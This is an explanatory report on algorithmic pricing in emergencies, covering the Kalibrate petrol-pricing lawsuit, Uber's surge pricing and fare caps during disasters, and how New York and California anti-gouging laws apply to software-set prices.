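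Kalibrate gives a different account on its website, saying that it keeps each customer's data separate, trains its optimisation models only on that customer's data and lets users reject any price. Economides reports that the company has also told people who asked that each customer's prices rely only on data that the customer entered. A court can determine whether this is true by examining the system. If it is, the product looks much like any other demand-estimating tool that several competitors happen to buy. If one station's sales figures feed into another's price, the case resembles the one against RealPage.

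The restoration button is harder to interpret. Petrol prices in some American cities jumped regularly before such software existed, with one large chain raising its price and others following within hours. Using the button to follow a jump automates that old habit, which may be lawful when each station decides for itself. But using it to start a jump would help only a retailer who expected others to follow, and the drivers argue that widespread use of the same software creates that expectation.

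The amounts in the suit should be treated with caution. The drivers estimate an average overcharge of about 6 cents a gallon, rising to 30 cents where many stations use the software. TTNews' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices* gives up to 22 cents for petrol and 33 cents for diesel. The 6 and 30 cents are the German results converted to Californian prices. The 30 cents is 4.5% of a pump price of about $6.70, so the estimate rises with crude oil prices even if the stations' behaviour stays the same. Applying the German 38% to the retail margin at Marathon's ARCO stations, which the complaint puts at about 37 cents in 2021, gives only 14 cents.

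Local market shares raise a further doubt. In the German data, margins rose only where both neighbouring stations had adopted the software. In Victorville, California, the retailers in the suit control 17 of 52 stations. If these were scattered at random, two neighbouring stations would both belong to the group only about one time in ten. The retailers' share in the other areas listed in the complaint ranges from 26% to 41%. The true number of users may be higher, because Kalibrate keeps most of its customers' names confidential and has advertised that it sets prices for eight of the ten largest American fuel retailers.

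Direct Californian evidence is thin so far. The drivers point to an Albertsons site where prices rose by 3 to 4 cents soon after it adopted the software, and to an investor presentation in which TravelCenters, a BP subsidiary, reported margin gains of more than $1 a gallon at certain sites. They also cite ARCO stations, where the margin rose from about 37 cents to as much as 67 cents between 2021 and 2022. But Marathon had licensed the program since at least 2020, and the drivers themselves attribute the increase only partly to a new strategy that favoured price over volume. Fuel markets were also in turmoil in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

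One Kalibrate brochure describes a strategy that would cut a station's volume by 2.2% and raise its weekly profit by $587. The drivers treat this as a sign of collusion, although a station with loyal customers could make the same trade-off on its own. The company's website now advertises an average gain of $331 a week and 1.9% more volume.

Crude oil, taxes and regulation do not fully explain California's petrol prices, and the unexplained surcharge complicates the case. It is typically 40 to 50 cents a gallon, according to S&P Global's *California gasoline lawsuit shifts focus to retailers after refinery crackdown* (2026). The complaint dates the surcharge to about 2015, before any retailer but Albertsons is alleged to have used the software, so something else must have caused most of it at first. Refinery closures have since cut the state's refining capacity by 30%, and the California Energy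 Commission has stopped treating the surcharge as pure excess profit. The war then raised prices to $7 a gallon in some places, and in May the state's fuel watchdog subpoenaed some station owners. Neither the surcharge nor the wartime price is enough on its own to show that the software affected prices.

Walmart responded that it was reviewing the complaint and would answer in court, and BP declined to comment. Marathon, 7-Eleven and Kalibrate did not reply to reporters' questions. The press has reported no ruling since. An early dispute may be over how much detail the drivers must provide to avoid dismissal. California lowered that requirement in January for claims under its antitrust law, but Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the lower standard applies in federal court,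 where this case is.

Canada's investigation of Kalibrate began before the oil shock. In July 2024, the Competition Bureau (2024) obtained a court order requiring the company to hand over records about its services to petrol stations, and said it had not concluded that there was any wrongdoing. The drivers quote an investigator's affidavit saying the Bureau had "reason to believe" that the software lessened competition. Such a belief is grounds for opening an inquiry but falls well short of a finding.

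### Why average margins cannot settle the question

Suppose a region has 100 petrol stations, and competition keeps the margin at 10p a litre. At 20 of the stations, neighbours use software that keeps their margins at 13.8p, which is 38% higher. The table shows what a regulator would see by comparing the average margin before and during a crisis.

| What happens | Average before | Average during | Change |
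|---|---|---|---|
| Software has no effect | 10.0p | 10.0p | none |
| Software raised margins at 20 stations before the crisis | 10.8p | 10.8p | none |
| Software starts to raise margins at 20 stations during the crisis | 10.0p | 10.8p | +0.8p |
| No software effect, but stations pass on falling costs three days late | 10.0p | 13.0p | +3.0p |

In the last row, the wholesale price falls by 1p a day, so a station that follows three days late earns an extra 3p for as long as the fall continues. The largest increase therefore appears where there is no coordination, while coordination that predates the crisis produces no change. This is the same baseline problem as in the canister town. Coordination that starts during the crisis produces an increase of 0.8p, but that could easily be lost in the ordinary movement of wholesale prices, and the Dutch regulator found that margins had become more volatile.

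Regulators could compare margins with a competitive benchmark instead of looking for a change in them. The British regulator did something like this when it called margins historically high. But high margins have many possible causes, such as rising wages and energy bills, fewer competitors, drivers who don't shop around, or pricing rules that respond to one another without any agreement. They help identify a particular cause only if the regulator can measure the others.

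A station's measured margin also depends on which cost is used. If a station fills its tanks on Monday at 100p and sells the fuel on Friday at 120p, when replacing it costs 110p, its margin is 20p over the purchase cost but 10p over the replacement cost. Using the purchase cost makes every station look like a profiteer when prices rise quickly, and can make a station that is slow to cut its prices appear to earn a normal margin when they fall. Companies that also own refineries can take their profit at an earlier stage, where a study of retail margins will miss it.

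Comparing pairs of neighbouring stations would be more revealing. Regulators could group the pairs by whether both, one or neither station used pricing software when the war began, then track each group's prices as oil prices rose and fell. If pairs with software at both stations cut their prices later than the others after the same fall in wholesale costs, the software would be a plausible cause. Regulators could then split those pairs by whether the two stations had the same software supplier, which would help to separate the effect of shared software from a general effect of fast repricing.

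The Californian case could produce the necessary records. According to the drivers, Albertsons has used Kalibrate since at least 2009, Marathon and EG America since at least 2020, Speedway since 2021, TravelCenters since 2023, and Walmart and Circle K since 2025. With these dates, economists could check how margins changed each time a chain adopted the software its neighbours already used, instead of having to infer the adoption dates as Assad and colleagues did. The program's logs could also show which prices the retailers' staff overrode, which stations started a restoration and which followed.

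## Case reports: ride-hailing fares during disasters and attacks

Ride-hailing fares are easier to study than petrol prices, because customers at a petrol station cannot tell whether a program or a manager set the price. With ride-hailing, everyone knows that software raises the fares, riders post screenshots of them, and the companies usually have to explain afterwards what they did. The record covers more than a decade, though most of it concerns Uber.

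### How a surge multiplier works

Uber introduced its surge multiplier in 2012. The app calculated a standard fare from the distance and time of a trip, then multiplied it by a number that was normally 1. At a multiplier of 2.5, a $20 ride cost $50. Riders had to accept the higher price before the app sent their request to nearby drivers, who saw surge areas in colour on a map.

The multiplier is meant to match the number of requests to the number of free cars, so it rises as the shortage of cars grows. Suppose 50 people in one district want a ride and 30 cars are free. If a multiplier of 1.5 puts off 15 people and attracts five more cars, there are 35 requests for 35 cars.

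Uber has not published its formula for surge multipliers. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) studied it from outside in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* by running 43 simulated copies of the rider app for four weeks in central San Francisco and midtown Manhattan. Every five seconds, each copy asked Uber's server for the nearest cars, the expected wait and the multiplier. Uber had divided both cities by hand into areas with separate multipliers, and the software reset them every five minutes. Each new value closely followed supply, demand and waiting times over the previous five minutes. Most surges lasted less than five minutes.

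Fares have since become harder to interpret. Uber and Lyft began moving to up-front fares around 2016, according to *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, a 2026 investigation by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. The rider now sees a single figure, which software calculates for each trip from traffic, weather and short-term changes in supply and demand. Early reports of emergency surges therefore tend to give a multiplier, while later ones compare a fare with what the rider remembers paying before.

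### Hurricane Sandy and the New York agreement

When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in late October 2012, Uber's software and staff followed their normal procedure, and riders paid twice the standard fare. After public complaints, Uber charged riders the standard fare but kept paying drivers double, which cost it $100,000 a day. It then restored the doubled fare and gave its own share to the drivers. This account comes from *Uber NYC and the Sandy Surge* (Walk, 2012), an opinion piece by a Google manager who knew members of Uber's team and thought they had handled the economics correctly but public relations badly.

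In April 2014 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote that Uber might have broken the state's price gouging law, and on 8 July he announced an agreement with the company. Vaughan reported in *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* that the agreement took effect at once, would last three years and obliged Uber to announce a similar national policy. Uber could still use surge pricing at ordinary busy times, such as New Year's Eve.

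The cap applied during an "abnormal disruption of the market", a term from the state's gouging law. City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* lists extreme weather, power shortages, strikes, civil disorder, war, and emergencies that lead to an official declaration. Under that reading, a blackout could trigger the cap before the governor declared an emergency. Uber's national policy was narrower and applied once officials had declared a disaster or state of emergency, according to the company's statement quoted in East Idaho News' *How Uber Chooses Its Surge Price Cap in Emergencies*.

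During a disruption, Uber could charge no more than its normal range of prices over the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days. BuzzFeed News' *Winter Storm Juno Will Be The First Test Of Uber Price Caps* (2015) explains that the next highest multiplier became the cap. The invented figures below show how the cap works for a ride with a standard fare of $20.

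| Day in the previous 60 | Highest multiplier | Price of the ride |
|---|---|---|
| New Year's Eve | 6.0 | $120 |
| Saturday before Christmas | 4.2 | $84 |
| Night of a stadium concert | 3.6 | $72 |
| A rainy Friday | 2.8 | $56 |
| All other days | 2.5 or less | $50 or less |

The first three days are excluded, so the cap is 2.8 times the normal fare, and a $20 ride can cost up to $56. Under a law that limits increases to 10%, the same ride could cost at most $22.

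Whether Uber leaves out the three most expensive days or only the three highest prices matters if one day has several high prices. Suppose the multiplier on New Year's Eve also stood at 5.5 for a few minutes. The cap is still 2.8 if Uber leaves out whole days, but if it leaves out only three individual prices, the 5.5 stays in the range and the ride can cost $110. Uber's description of its national policy refers to the highest-priced days, which is the stricter reading.

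A cap based on recent prices also depends on the season. Uber's cap for a January storm comes from a period that includes New Year's Eve, so it can be higher than the cap for an October storm, which follows two quieter months. Because the rule uses each day's highest price, a five-minute surge on a rainy Friday can set the cap for a week-long emergency.

Six months after the agreement, Uber capped fares in New York at 2.8 times the normal fare, which would have allowed the doubled fare that led to the agreement. The agreement limited extreme fares but left the company free to charge well over the usual price in a disaster.

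### From the Sydney siege to London Bridge

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in Sydney's central business district, and people trying to leave the area requested more rides than there were cars. GeekWire (2014) reported fares of more than four times the normal rate, with a minimum of $100 per ride. After an outcry on social media, Uber made rides out of the district free and promised refunds. Curran, speaking for Uber, later admitted that the company should have stopped the surge pricing immediately. She said that nobody paid to leave the district that day, and that Uber fully refunded the surge charges from earlier in the day. Five months before, Uber had promised to limit surge pricing in emergencies across the United States, but it was unclear whether the limits applied in Australia.

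Snowstorms are easier to plan for because forecasters can predict them. Before the blizzard of January 2015, Uber announced caps of 2.8 times the normal fare in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, while Lyft limited its increases to double, according to Fortune (2015). Uber gave its share of the fares to the American Red Cross. In the storm of January 2016, Uber's New York cap was 3.5 times the normal fare for uberX, its cheaper service, and 2.8 times for the more expensive Uber Black, according to Fortune (2016). Digital Trends reported that the cap was to run from 8 a.m. on Saturday until the mayor declared the snow emergency over. Lyft turned off its own version of surge pricing wherever officials had declared an emergency, including Washington, Virginia and Maryland.

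Assuming Uber followed the formula, its uberX cap was higher in 2016 because fares had been higher during the preceding two months. Riders therefore had less protection after an expensive holiday season than after a cheap one. The caps were only maximums and do not show what riders paid.

After a bomb exploded in the Chelsea district of New York on the evening of 17 September 2016, riders found that Uber fares had nearly doubled. Uber said that it removed the increase almost as soon as it learned of the explosion, and it worked to refund those who had paid. Roberts (2016), in *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing*, notes that Uber's tweet announcing the suspension came well before the complaints he quotes. The riders may have been mistaken, or may have posted some time after their trips.

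After the London Bridge attack in June 2017, Uber took nearly an hour to suspend surge pricing. If the software still reset fare multipliers every five minutes, it could have changed them about ten times before a person stepped in.

### Uber's central team and the deal with New South Wales

Until 2018, Uber's local offices decided when an event was serious enough to limit fares. Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018) reports that Uber moved this decision to a central security team that monitors all its service areas around the clock. The team caps fares when it detects an emergency and refunds charges from before it noticed. Riders can also report an emergency through the app. Unlike the 2014 national policy, the procedure starts when Uber's staff recognise an emergency, without waiting for an official declaration.

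The new procedure still depends on someone noticing the problem. On 12 April 2022 a gunman attacked passengers at a subway station in Brooklyn, and fares rose after the city sent alerts telling people to avoid the area. Uber and Lyft then turned off surge pricing around the station, and Uber capped fares across the city. Uber promised to work on refunds for anyone with "unintended charges" (Davalos 2022, *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting*). Lyft said only that it was adjusting some riders' fares.

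The clearest timeline comes from a railway failure in Sydney on 8 March 2023, when a fault in the digital radio system stopped every train in the city shortly before the afternoon peak and stranded 250,000 commuters. The New Daily (2023) reports that surge pricing ran from 2.45pm until Uber added a cap at 3.45pm. Some riders said they had paid up to $500 for trips that usually cost about $40, and one posted a quote of $216 for a $20 journey. Trains got the all-clear just after 4pm, about 15 minutes after the cap began, but delays lasted into the next morning.

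Uber said the transport authority had warned it about earlier disruptions but not this one. Its own systems, however, had been recording the rush of requests for an hour. A fixed maximum fare in the program would have limited prices before anyone knew why people were requesting cars, but it would also limit them when demand is high without an emergency, as on New Year's Eve.

Uber automatically refunded any amount charged above the cap at any time during the outage, but it didn't publish the cap. If the cap was double the usual fare, someone who had paid $500 for a $40 trip would have got back $420 and still paid $80. A rider who saw the $216 quote and walked home got nothing, so refund totals don't include that loss.

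Three months later, the government of New South Wales announced an arrangement with Uber. *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* (NSW Government) describes a direct line between the state's Transport Management Centre and Uber's regional security team. When public transport breaks down, Uber limits the surge until other transport is in place and demand has fallen, and it can message drivers asking them to come out. Some surge remains as an incentive for drivers. The transport minister, Jo Haylen, said that fares would not exceed twice the regular rate, according to Dettre and Costin in *Aust-first deal limits Uber charges in train meltdowns*. Asked what Uber got in return, she answered "reputational protection".

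The Australian arrangement addresses the delay that left Sydney riders facing uncapped fares for an hour. New York's agreement set a formula for the cap but relied on Uber to notice a disruption, which is harder for a bombing than for a blizzard. In New South Wales, the officials who first learn that the trains have stopped can call the company. The ceiling is also simpler, since a $20 ride can cost at most $40, regardless of what riders paid at busy times such as Christmas. But New York's cap was Uber's way of complying with a price-gouging law, and the attorney general could demand the company's records. The New South Wales deal is an undertaking that depends mostly on Uber's concern for its reputation, and other ride-hailing companies had not joined when the government announced it.

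Riders also found the cap hard to check. In January 2025, strikes and severe storms disrupted Sydney's trains on two consecutive days, and Uber capped its fares on both. Packer, in *'Not fair': Uber fare prices double as trains cancelled amid rail dispute*, found that a trip costing $18 earlier in the month had risen to $38. Another rider paid $35 for a trip they expected to cost $14. These fares are 2.1 and 2.5 times what the riders compared them with, so they look too high for a cap of twice the standard fare. The cap may have been set higher, or the riders may have remembered an unusually low fare. Storms also slow traffic, and a longer trip can raise the standard fare before any surge applies. Uber declined to disclose the cap, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

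During the Spanish blackout three months later, Cabify's Barcelona fares reportedly rose about as much as Uber's fares had during the Sydney siege more than ten years earlier.

### Whether higher fares bring out drivers

Companies defend surge pricing in emergencies mainly by arguing that it puts more cars on the road, but most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary busy nights.

*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, examines a sold-out Ariana Grande concert at Madison Square Garden in New York in March 2015. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber, which also supplied the data. When the concert ended, up to four times the usual number of people opened the app nearby. Over 75 minutes, the fare multiplier ranged from 1 to 1.8 and was above 1 for 35 minutes. The number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level, the share of requests that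 ended in a trip held steady, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes. At standard fares, the drivers would have earned 13% less for the same trips.

The increase in drivers does not prove that the fares attracted them. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have known when the concert would end and gone there because passengers would be easy to find.

Their second case is closer to an experiment. At 1.24am on 1 January 2015, a fault shut down surge pricing across New York for 26 minutes, at one of the busiest times of the year. Fares fell from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate. Riders quickly took the available cars, waits grew, and most people who asked for a ride did not get one. This is good evidence that high fares reduce requests to a number that the cars can serve. It provides little evidence of how fares affect the supply of drivers, because the same fault stopped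 Uber from recording how many were on the road.

Using measurements from outside the company, Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that surges had a small positive effect on the number of cars and a large negative effect on the number of rides. This suggests that surge pricing balances the market mostly by persuading riders to wait or travel another way. Wealthy riders would find it easier to pay the higher fare, which is the usual objection to letting prices ration essentials.

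Even so, riders as a group may gain from surge pricing. In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used Uber's data to model riders, drivers and the matching between them, and compared surge pricing with a single fare level chosen by Uber. For every $100 that riders spent, surge pricing made them $3.57 better off and drivers 98 cents worse off. Riders at all income levels benefited, while drivers who worked long hours lost the most. Castillo's 2020 draft put the riders' gain at $5.25, so the estimate depends a good deal on how the model is built.

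These are averages across a market, where a rider who pays more on Saturday night may pay less on Tuesday morning. The benefit to someone who needs one ride during a siege could be quite different. The comparison also assumes that Uber could adjust its general fare level, whereas an emergency cap limits only extreme fares.

Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that after lasting increases in Uber's fares, drivers at first earned more per hour and then worked more hours. This finding is more useful for understanding the week after a hurricane, when a city needs more transport every day, than the first 40 minutes after an explosion.

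Drivers cannot legally respond to higher fares when a travel ban closes the roads. When New York's governor banned travel during the January 2016 storm, Uber suspended its service in the city, as the local blog Gowanus Lounge reported. Lyft had said it would also pause service wherever officials imposed a ban.

Danger is a harder case, because the roads are open but drivers have reason to stay away. Primack (2015), in *Uber caps surge pricing during blizzard, but people still complain*, doubted that 2.8 times the fare would be enough to get drivers out in a blizzard, particularly as they paid for their own car insurance. Supporters of Uber made a similar point after the Chelsea bomb, arguing that few people would drive towards an explosion for the usual fare. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by data. The concert and New Year's Eve involved no physical danger. Reluctance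 to work on a holiday is at least similar, because money can overcome it, but it is unknown whether doubling the fare also overcomes fear.

During the January 2016 snowstorm, Lyft turned off surge pricing in several areas, while Uber's policy was to cap its own. Comparing the companies' records could show which of them filled a larger share of requests during the storm, but no such comparison appears to have been published.

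Another approach, which Uber used in response to Sandy, is to pay drivers the surge rate and charge riders the normal fare. This keeps the incentive for drivers and avoids accusations of gouging, but it cost Uber $100,000 a day when the company was still small. It also doesn't limit requests. If most of the benefit of a surge comes from reducing demand, as the outside measurements suggest, riders paying the normal fare would face the same long waits as on New Year's Eve. The app would then need another way to decide who gets a car, such as first come, first served or priority for people nearest the danger.

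The incentive is also weaker if the company keeps more of the money. In 2015, Uber took 20% of each fare. In its 2026 tests, Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5%. If a surge adds $20 to a fare, the driver gets $16 of it at the old rate but $11 if the company keeps 45%. Both companies dispute the figures. Uber puts its share at around 20% and Lyft at well below 30%, mainly because they don't count the money they spend on insurance. Drivers may also receive a larger share of a surge than of an ordinary fare, which the tests did not measure separately.

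### One trip, many fares

These caps and refunds all depend on knowing the normal fare. The normal fare was easy to determine when Uber applied one multiplier to published rates. In their trial runs in 2013 and 2014, Chen, Mislove and Wilson put all 43 simulated phones in one spot, and every phone received the same multiplier. In April 2015, riders in the same area began to see different multipliers, and Uber's engineers confirmed that this was a bug.

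By 2026, riders routinely saw different fares for the same trip. In March and April, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check prices on 30 routes in 17 American states, half on Uber and half on Lyft. On a typical route, the highest group of prices was 42.4% above the lowest. Consumer Reports first published a figure of 49.8%, but removed the prices affected by three volunteer errors that Uber identified. For an 18-mile Lyft ride across Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices, and the highest was more than double the lowest.

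Volunteers generally checked a route within six minutes of one another. A surge could begin or end in that time if fares still change as often as they did in 2015, so prices from the same minute are better evidence. At 8.26pm, 37 people looked up the same five-mile Lyft ride in Atlanta. Before discounts, some saw about $12.93 and others $14.99. After discounts, the prices ranged from $2.28 to $14.99.

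Uber and Lyft deny that they personalise base fares, though both use personal data to target discounts. They attribute the fare differences to the constantly changing market and to details such as imprecise phone locations. Lyft adds that dozens of people checking one route could have raised demand for it. Consumer Reports did not control for the supply of drivers or for traffic, so it cannot rule out all of these explanations. Lyft's explanation about demand is the weakest, since there were few volunteers for a large city, and in 2014 the 43 simulated phones did not trigger a surge even in quiet areas at night.

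For an anti-gouging law, the size of the differences matters more than their cause. On an ordinary evening, some Atlanta riders paid 16% more than others. Suppose officials declare an emergency after a storm there, and the law limits increases to 10%. Lyft could then charge at most $14.21 if the baseline is the lower fare of $12.92, or $16.49 if it is the higher fare of $14.99. A fare of $15.50 would be an illegal 20% increase for one rider and a lawful 3% increase for another.

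Fake discounts can also inflate the baseline for a price limit. One volunteer saw a Florida fare cut from $82.08 to $65.95, but more than 40 others saw roughly the same price, most of them without any discount. Consumer Reports judged that 12.4% of all advertised discounts were fake in this way. Uber responds that a crossed-out price next to a phrase such as "Fares lower than usual" only compares the fare with past fares. If a company could use the crossed-out price as its baseline, a 10% limit on increases would allow a fare of $90.29, 37% more than riders had been paying. The baseline therefore has to be a price that people paid.

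Uber objects more broadly that its platform has no true baseline price, because every trip takes place under different conditions. Keith Chen, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped create Uber's surge algorithm, disagrees. He told Consumer Reports that the prices many volunteers converged on were "indeed a baseline". Uber's own conduct also counts against the objection, because the company could not have refunded everything above a cap after the Sydney rail failure, or limited fares to twice the regular rate, without some figure for each trip's normal fare.

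That figure may be the software's estimate of a normal fare, which riders may never have paid, and only the company can see how the software calculates it. A regulator could avoid the dispute by using the median fare that riders paid for similar trips, at the same time of day, in the weeks before the emergency. It would need the company's trip records. Uber and Lyft keep their pricing data private, although the 2014 agreement required Uber to give New York's attorney general documents on request.

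## The text of anti-gouging laws applied to an automated seller

Anti-gouging statutes bind every seller of the goods they cover, whereas Uber's fare caps came from company policy and negotiated agreements and bind only Uber. New York's statute, section 396-r of its General Business Law, dates from 1979. California's is section 396 of its Penal Code. Neither text mentions software. Both apply most easily to a merchant who has a usual price, learns of a disaster and decides to charge more.

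### Where such laws exist

The states are the main regulators of price gouging in the United States. *Regulating Economic Opportunism in Postdisaster Markets* (Helveston, 2024) cites a 2022 count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that found price-gouging laws in 37 states. Two of these, Michigan and Ohio, have only general consumer protection statutes, so a stricter count is 35. A 2021 count that included emergency regulations reached 42. Some states without a specific statute prosecute gouging under general consumer law or issue emergency orders, and others do nothing. The legislatures had no model law to copy, so the statutes differ on almost every element. A seller whose software sets one national price must comply with all of them.

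No general federal law forbids price gouging. Helveston names the Defense Production Act as the main exception. Federal prosecutors used it during the pandemic against people who hoarded scarce medical supplies.

The UK and the EU have no general anti-gouging statute. The UK's Competition Act 1998 and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit unfair prices only when a dominant firm charges them, so a corner shop that triples the price of torches in a blackout breaks neither law. EU member states can adopt stricter rules, as Spain has.

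### The trigger

New York's law applies during an "abnormal disruption of the market". The current text, on the New York State Senate's *Price gouging* page, defines this as any change in the market, "whether actual or imminently threatened", that results from causes such as bad weather, a power failure, a strike, civil disorder or war. The law requires no official declaration for these causes.

California's law takes effect when the president, the governor, or a city or county declares an emergency. According to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*, it generally applies for 30 days, or 180 days for reconstruction and emergency cleanup services, unless officials extend it.

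Suppose the power fails at noon, a program doubles the price of batteries at one o'clock, and the governor declares an emergency at seven. In New York, the seller may be breaking the law from one o'clock. In California, the price is lawful until the declaration and may remain lawful afterward, because the declaration also sets the baseline price for measuring increases.

Software can follow the Californian trigger more easily, since a declaration has a date and a place. Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, publishes a list of the protections in force. Its *Price Gouging* gave 22 June 2026 as the end date for one set of protections in six counties, after storms in late December 2025. The list covers the governor's declarations, but the attorney general tells people to ask the city or county about local ones. The limits can also apply outside the disaster area, so a program cannot rely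 on the shop's location alone. The attorney general says that if a fire in San Diego County sends people to neighbouring Imperial County, hotels there may not raise their rates by more than 10% to exploit the demand.

A New York program has no such list, so it would have to determine whether a snowfall has disrupted the market or is about to. In January 2026 the attorney general proposed a rule with examples of weather that counts as a disruption. A consumer alert can also serve as a signal. According to *New York warns against price gouging during coastal storm* (2026), the attorney general issued one in September while the wind, rain and possible flooding were still forecast.

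### Covered goods

New York's law covers whatever the public needs to stay healthy and safe. The September alert gave drinking water, petrol, hotel rooms and transportation as examples. California's law names categories, including food, medical supplies, building materials, housing, motor fuel and emergency supplies such as batteries, candles and nappies. The attorney general calls the listed items examples, so an unlisted item may still be covered.

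A pricing agent works with product codes, so someone has to mark in advance which codes the law covers. Batteries are easy to classify, but a phone charger or a camping stove takes judgement, and the answer may depend on the disaster. A seller who doesn't want to make that judgement during a storm could apply the price limit to the whole catalogue.

Ride-hailing fares are an uncertain case in California. The attorney general lists "transportation" among the covered services, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 380* (2025) reproduces a definition describing companies that move, store or transport "personal or business property". Read literally, this covers moving companies but not passenger transport. Courts must interpret the statute liberally, however, so they could still include passengers. A program that sets fares in both New York and California might therefore face a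 limit only in New York.

### The baseline price of something that has no fixed price

New York's statute sets the baseline at the price at which the seller sold or offered the goods "in the usual course of business immediately prior to the onset" of the disruption. California uses the price the seller charged immediately before the declaration. A shop with price stickers can easily identify that price, but an agent that reprices every five minutes has hundreds of recent prices, and the last one before the event may be unusually high or low for no important reason.

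Under California's law, a seller who was offering an item at a reduced price just before the emergency declaration may use its normal price as the baseline for the price cap. That helps a shop whose software had cut prices in a price war, but it also gives sellers a reason to describe an ordinary price as a discount. The crossed-out ride-hailing fares that Consumer Reports judged to be fake would not qualify as normal prices, because riders did not normally pay them.

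In March 2023, New York's attorney general proposed using a median price as the baseline for sellers who use dynamic pricing. Summaries of the draft differ on which prices the median includes. Restaurant Dive describes a median for the same good, at the same time of day and in the same area, across the week before the disruption. National Law Review's *Proposed New York Price Gouging Rules Expand Coverage and Provide Clarity* (2023) describes the median at the same time one week earlier, which could mean the prices of a single evening.

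Suppose a ride at 6 pm cost $20, $22, $24, $20, $30, $21 and $23 on the seven days before a storm. The median fare is $22. The table shows what a 10% limit would allow using the median and some alternatives as the baseline.

| Baseline | Fare | Fare plus 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven fares | $22.00 | $24.20 |
| Average of the seven fares | $22.86 | $25.14 |
| Fare on the last evening | $23.00 | $25.30 |
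| Fare exactly a week earlier | $20.00 | $22.00 |
| Highest of the seven fares | $30.00 | $33.00 |

A storm fare of $45 exceeds every limit in the table. It could still pass a cap based on past peaks, like the one Uber accepted in New York in 2014, because 2.8 times a standard fare of $20 is $56. The choice among the lower baselines matters for modest increases. For example, a $25 fare exceeds the limit based on the median but not the one based on the average.

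The median has a practical advantage over the average and the last price because one concert night cannot move it far. If the $30 fare had been $90, the median would still be $22, while the average would rise to $31.43. The median would shift substantially only if the software charged high fares on at least four of the seven evenings. The R Street Institute objects that the rule penalises responsiveness because it holds sellers to a median even when their costs change abruptly. The cost defence addresses changes in costs, but objecting to limits on price increases driven by demand means disagreeing with anti-gouging law itself.

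The draft that the attorney general published in February 2025 still included the median, in section 600.5. It is less clear whether the median survived in the six rules she finalised on 28 January 2026. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Understanding New York's New Price Gouging Rules* (2026), a law firm's memo, describes what the rules say about excessive increases, unfair leverage, new products and costs, but mentions neither a median nor algorithmic prices. This is weak evidence that the attorney general dropped the provision, because the memo may not cover all six rules. The statute's own baseline applies in any case, and a court could accept a median as a fair measure of the price in the usual course of business.

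California has no formula for dynamic prices. The law firm Proskauer suggests that sellers with more complicated pricing may have to calculate averages or borrow the baselines that other states use.

### Price rises before the baseline date

Software often raises prices before officials act, particularly when a forecast sends people to the shops. Suppose a case of water costs $10 through Monday. As a hurricane approaches and sales speed up, the shop's program raises the price by $1 a day, from $11 on Tuesday to $14 on Friday. The governor declares an emergency on Friday evening. The table compares the highest price allowed under each baseline if the law permits a 10% increase.

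| Baseline | Price | Price plus 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Last price before the declaration | $14.00 | $15.40 |
| Median of the seven days before the declaration | $11.00 | $12.10 |
| Average of the 30 days before the declaration | $10.33 | $11.37 |
| Last price before the storm began to affect sales | $10.00 | $11.00 |

With the first baseline, the shop can charge 54% more than it did on Monday and still comply with a 10% limit. The program will nearly always react to customers before the governor declares an emergency, so it does not need to anticipate the declaration.

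New York's statute guards against this by taking its baseline from before the onset of the disruption and by letting a disruption begin when it is only "imminently threatened". An attorney general could argue that Tuesday's rush for water marked the onset, so the baseline is $10. The seller could reply that the storm was still far away on Tuesday and that the onset came on Thursday, which would make the baseline Wednesday's price of $12. The shop's records may settle the matter, since they show when sales started to climb and when the program responded.

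California's basic rule is in the first row of the table, but the text in the 2025 bill also allows the baseline to be the price "prior to a date set in the proclamation or declaration". The bill's summary doesn't list this wording among its changes, so it appears to be existing law. A governor who signs on Friday can therefore set Monday as the date and bring the limit down to $11. This protection works only if the official remembers to set a date and somebody knows when prices began to move. After a sudden blackout, the date is easy to choose because the morning of the same day will do.

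Florida prohibits a price that grossly exceeds the average over the 30 days before the emergency declaration. The law doesn't name a percentage, so the 10% in the table is only for comparison. Four days of higher prices before the declaration raise that average only slightly. A slowly developing emergency weakens the protection, because after 30 days at $14 the average is also $14.

All three statutes use the seller's ordinary price as the starting point, so none corrects for prices that software raised months earlier.

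### The permitted increase

California's statute allows price increases of up to 10% during an emergency. New York's prohibits "unconscionably excessive" prices without giving a figure, and courts decide which prices qualify. A price can qualify because the excess is extreme, because the seller used unfair leverage or unconscionable means, or through a combination of both.

One of the two ways the attorney general can make an initial case is to show a gross disparity between the seller's price and its own baseline. The 2026 rules presume that any increase above 10% is a gross disparity. According to Troutman Pepper's *New York AG Proposes Rules to Strengthen Price Gouging Law* (2023), the attorney general chose 10% because it is the most common threshold in the country and New York City also uses it. Unlike California's limit, the threshold is not a safe harbour. Law firm commentary on the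 2023 draft warned that a smaller increase could still break the law.

The other way is to show that the seller charged far more than the price at which buyers could readily get similar goods nearby. After the ice storm of January 1998, a shop in the Watertown area sold generators for $1,200 while other retailers charged less than half that, and the appeal court in *People v. Beach Boys Equipment Co., Inc* (FindLaw) upheld the finding of gouging. This test works against a single seller who overcharges, but not if every shop in town uses a rule that matches the others' prices, because then there is no lower price to compare.

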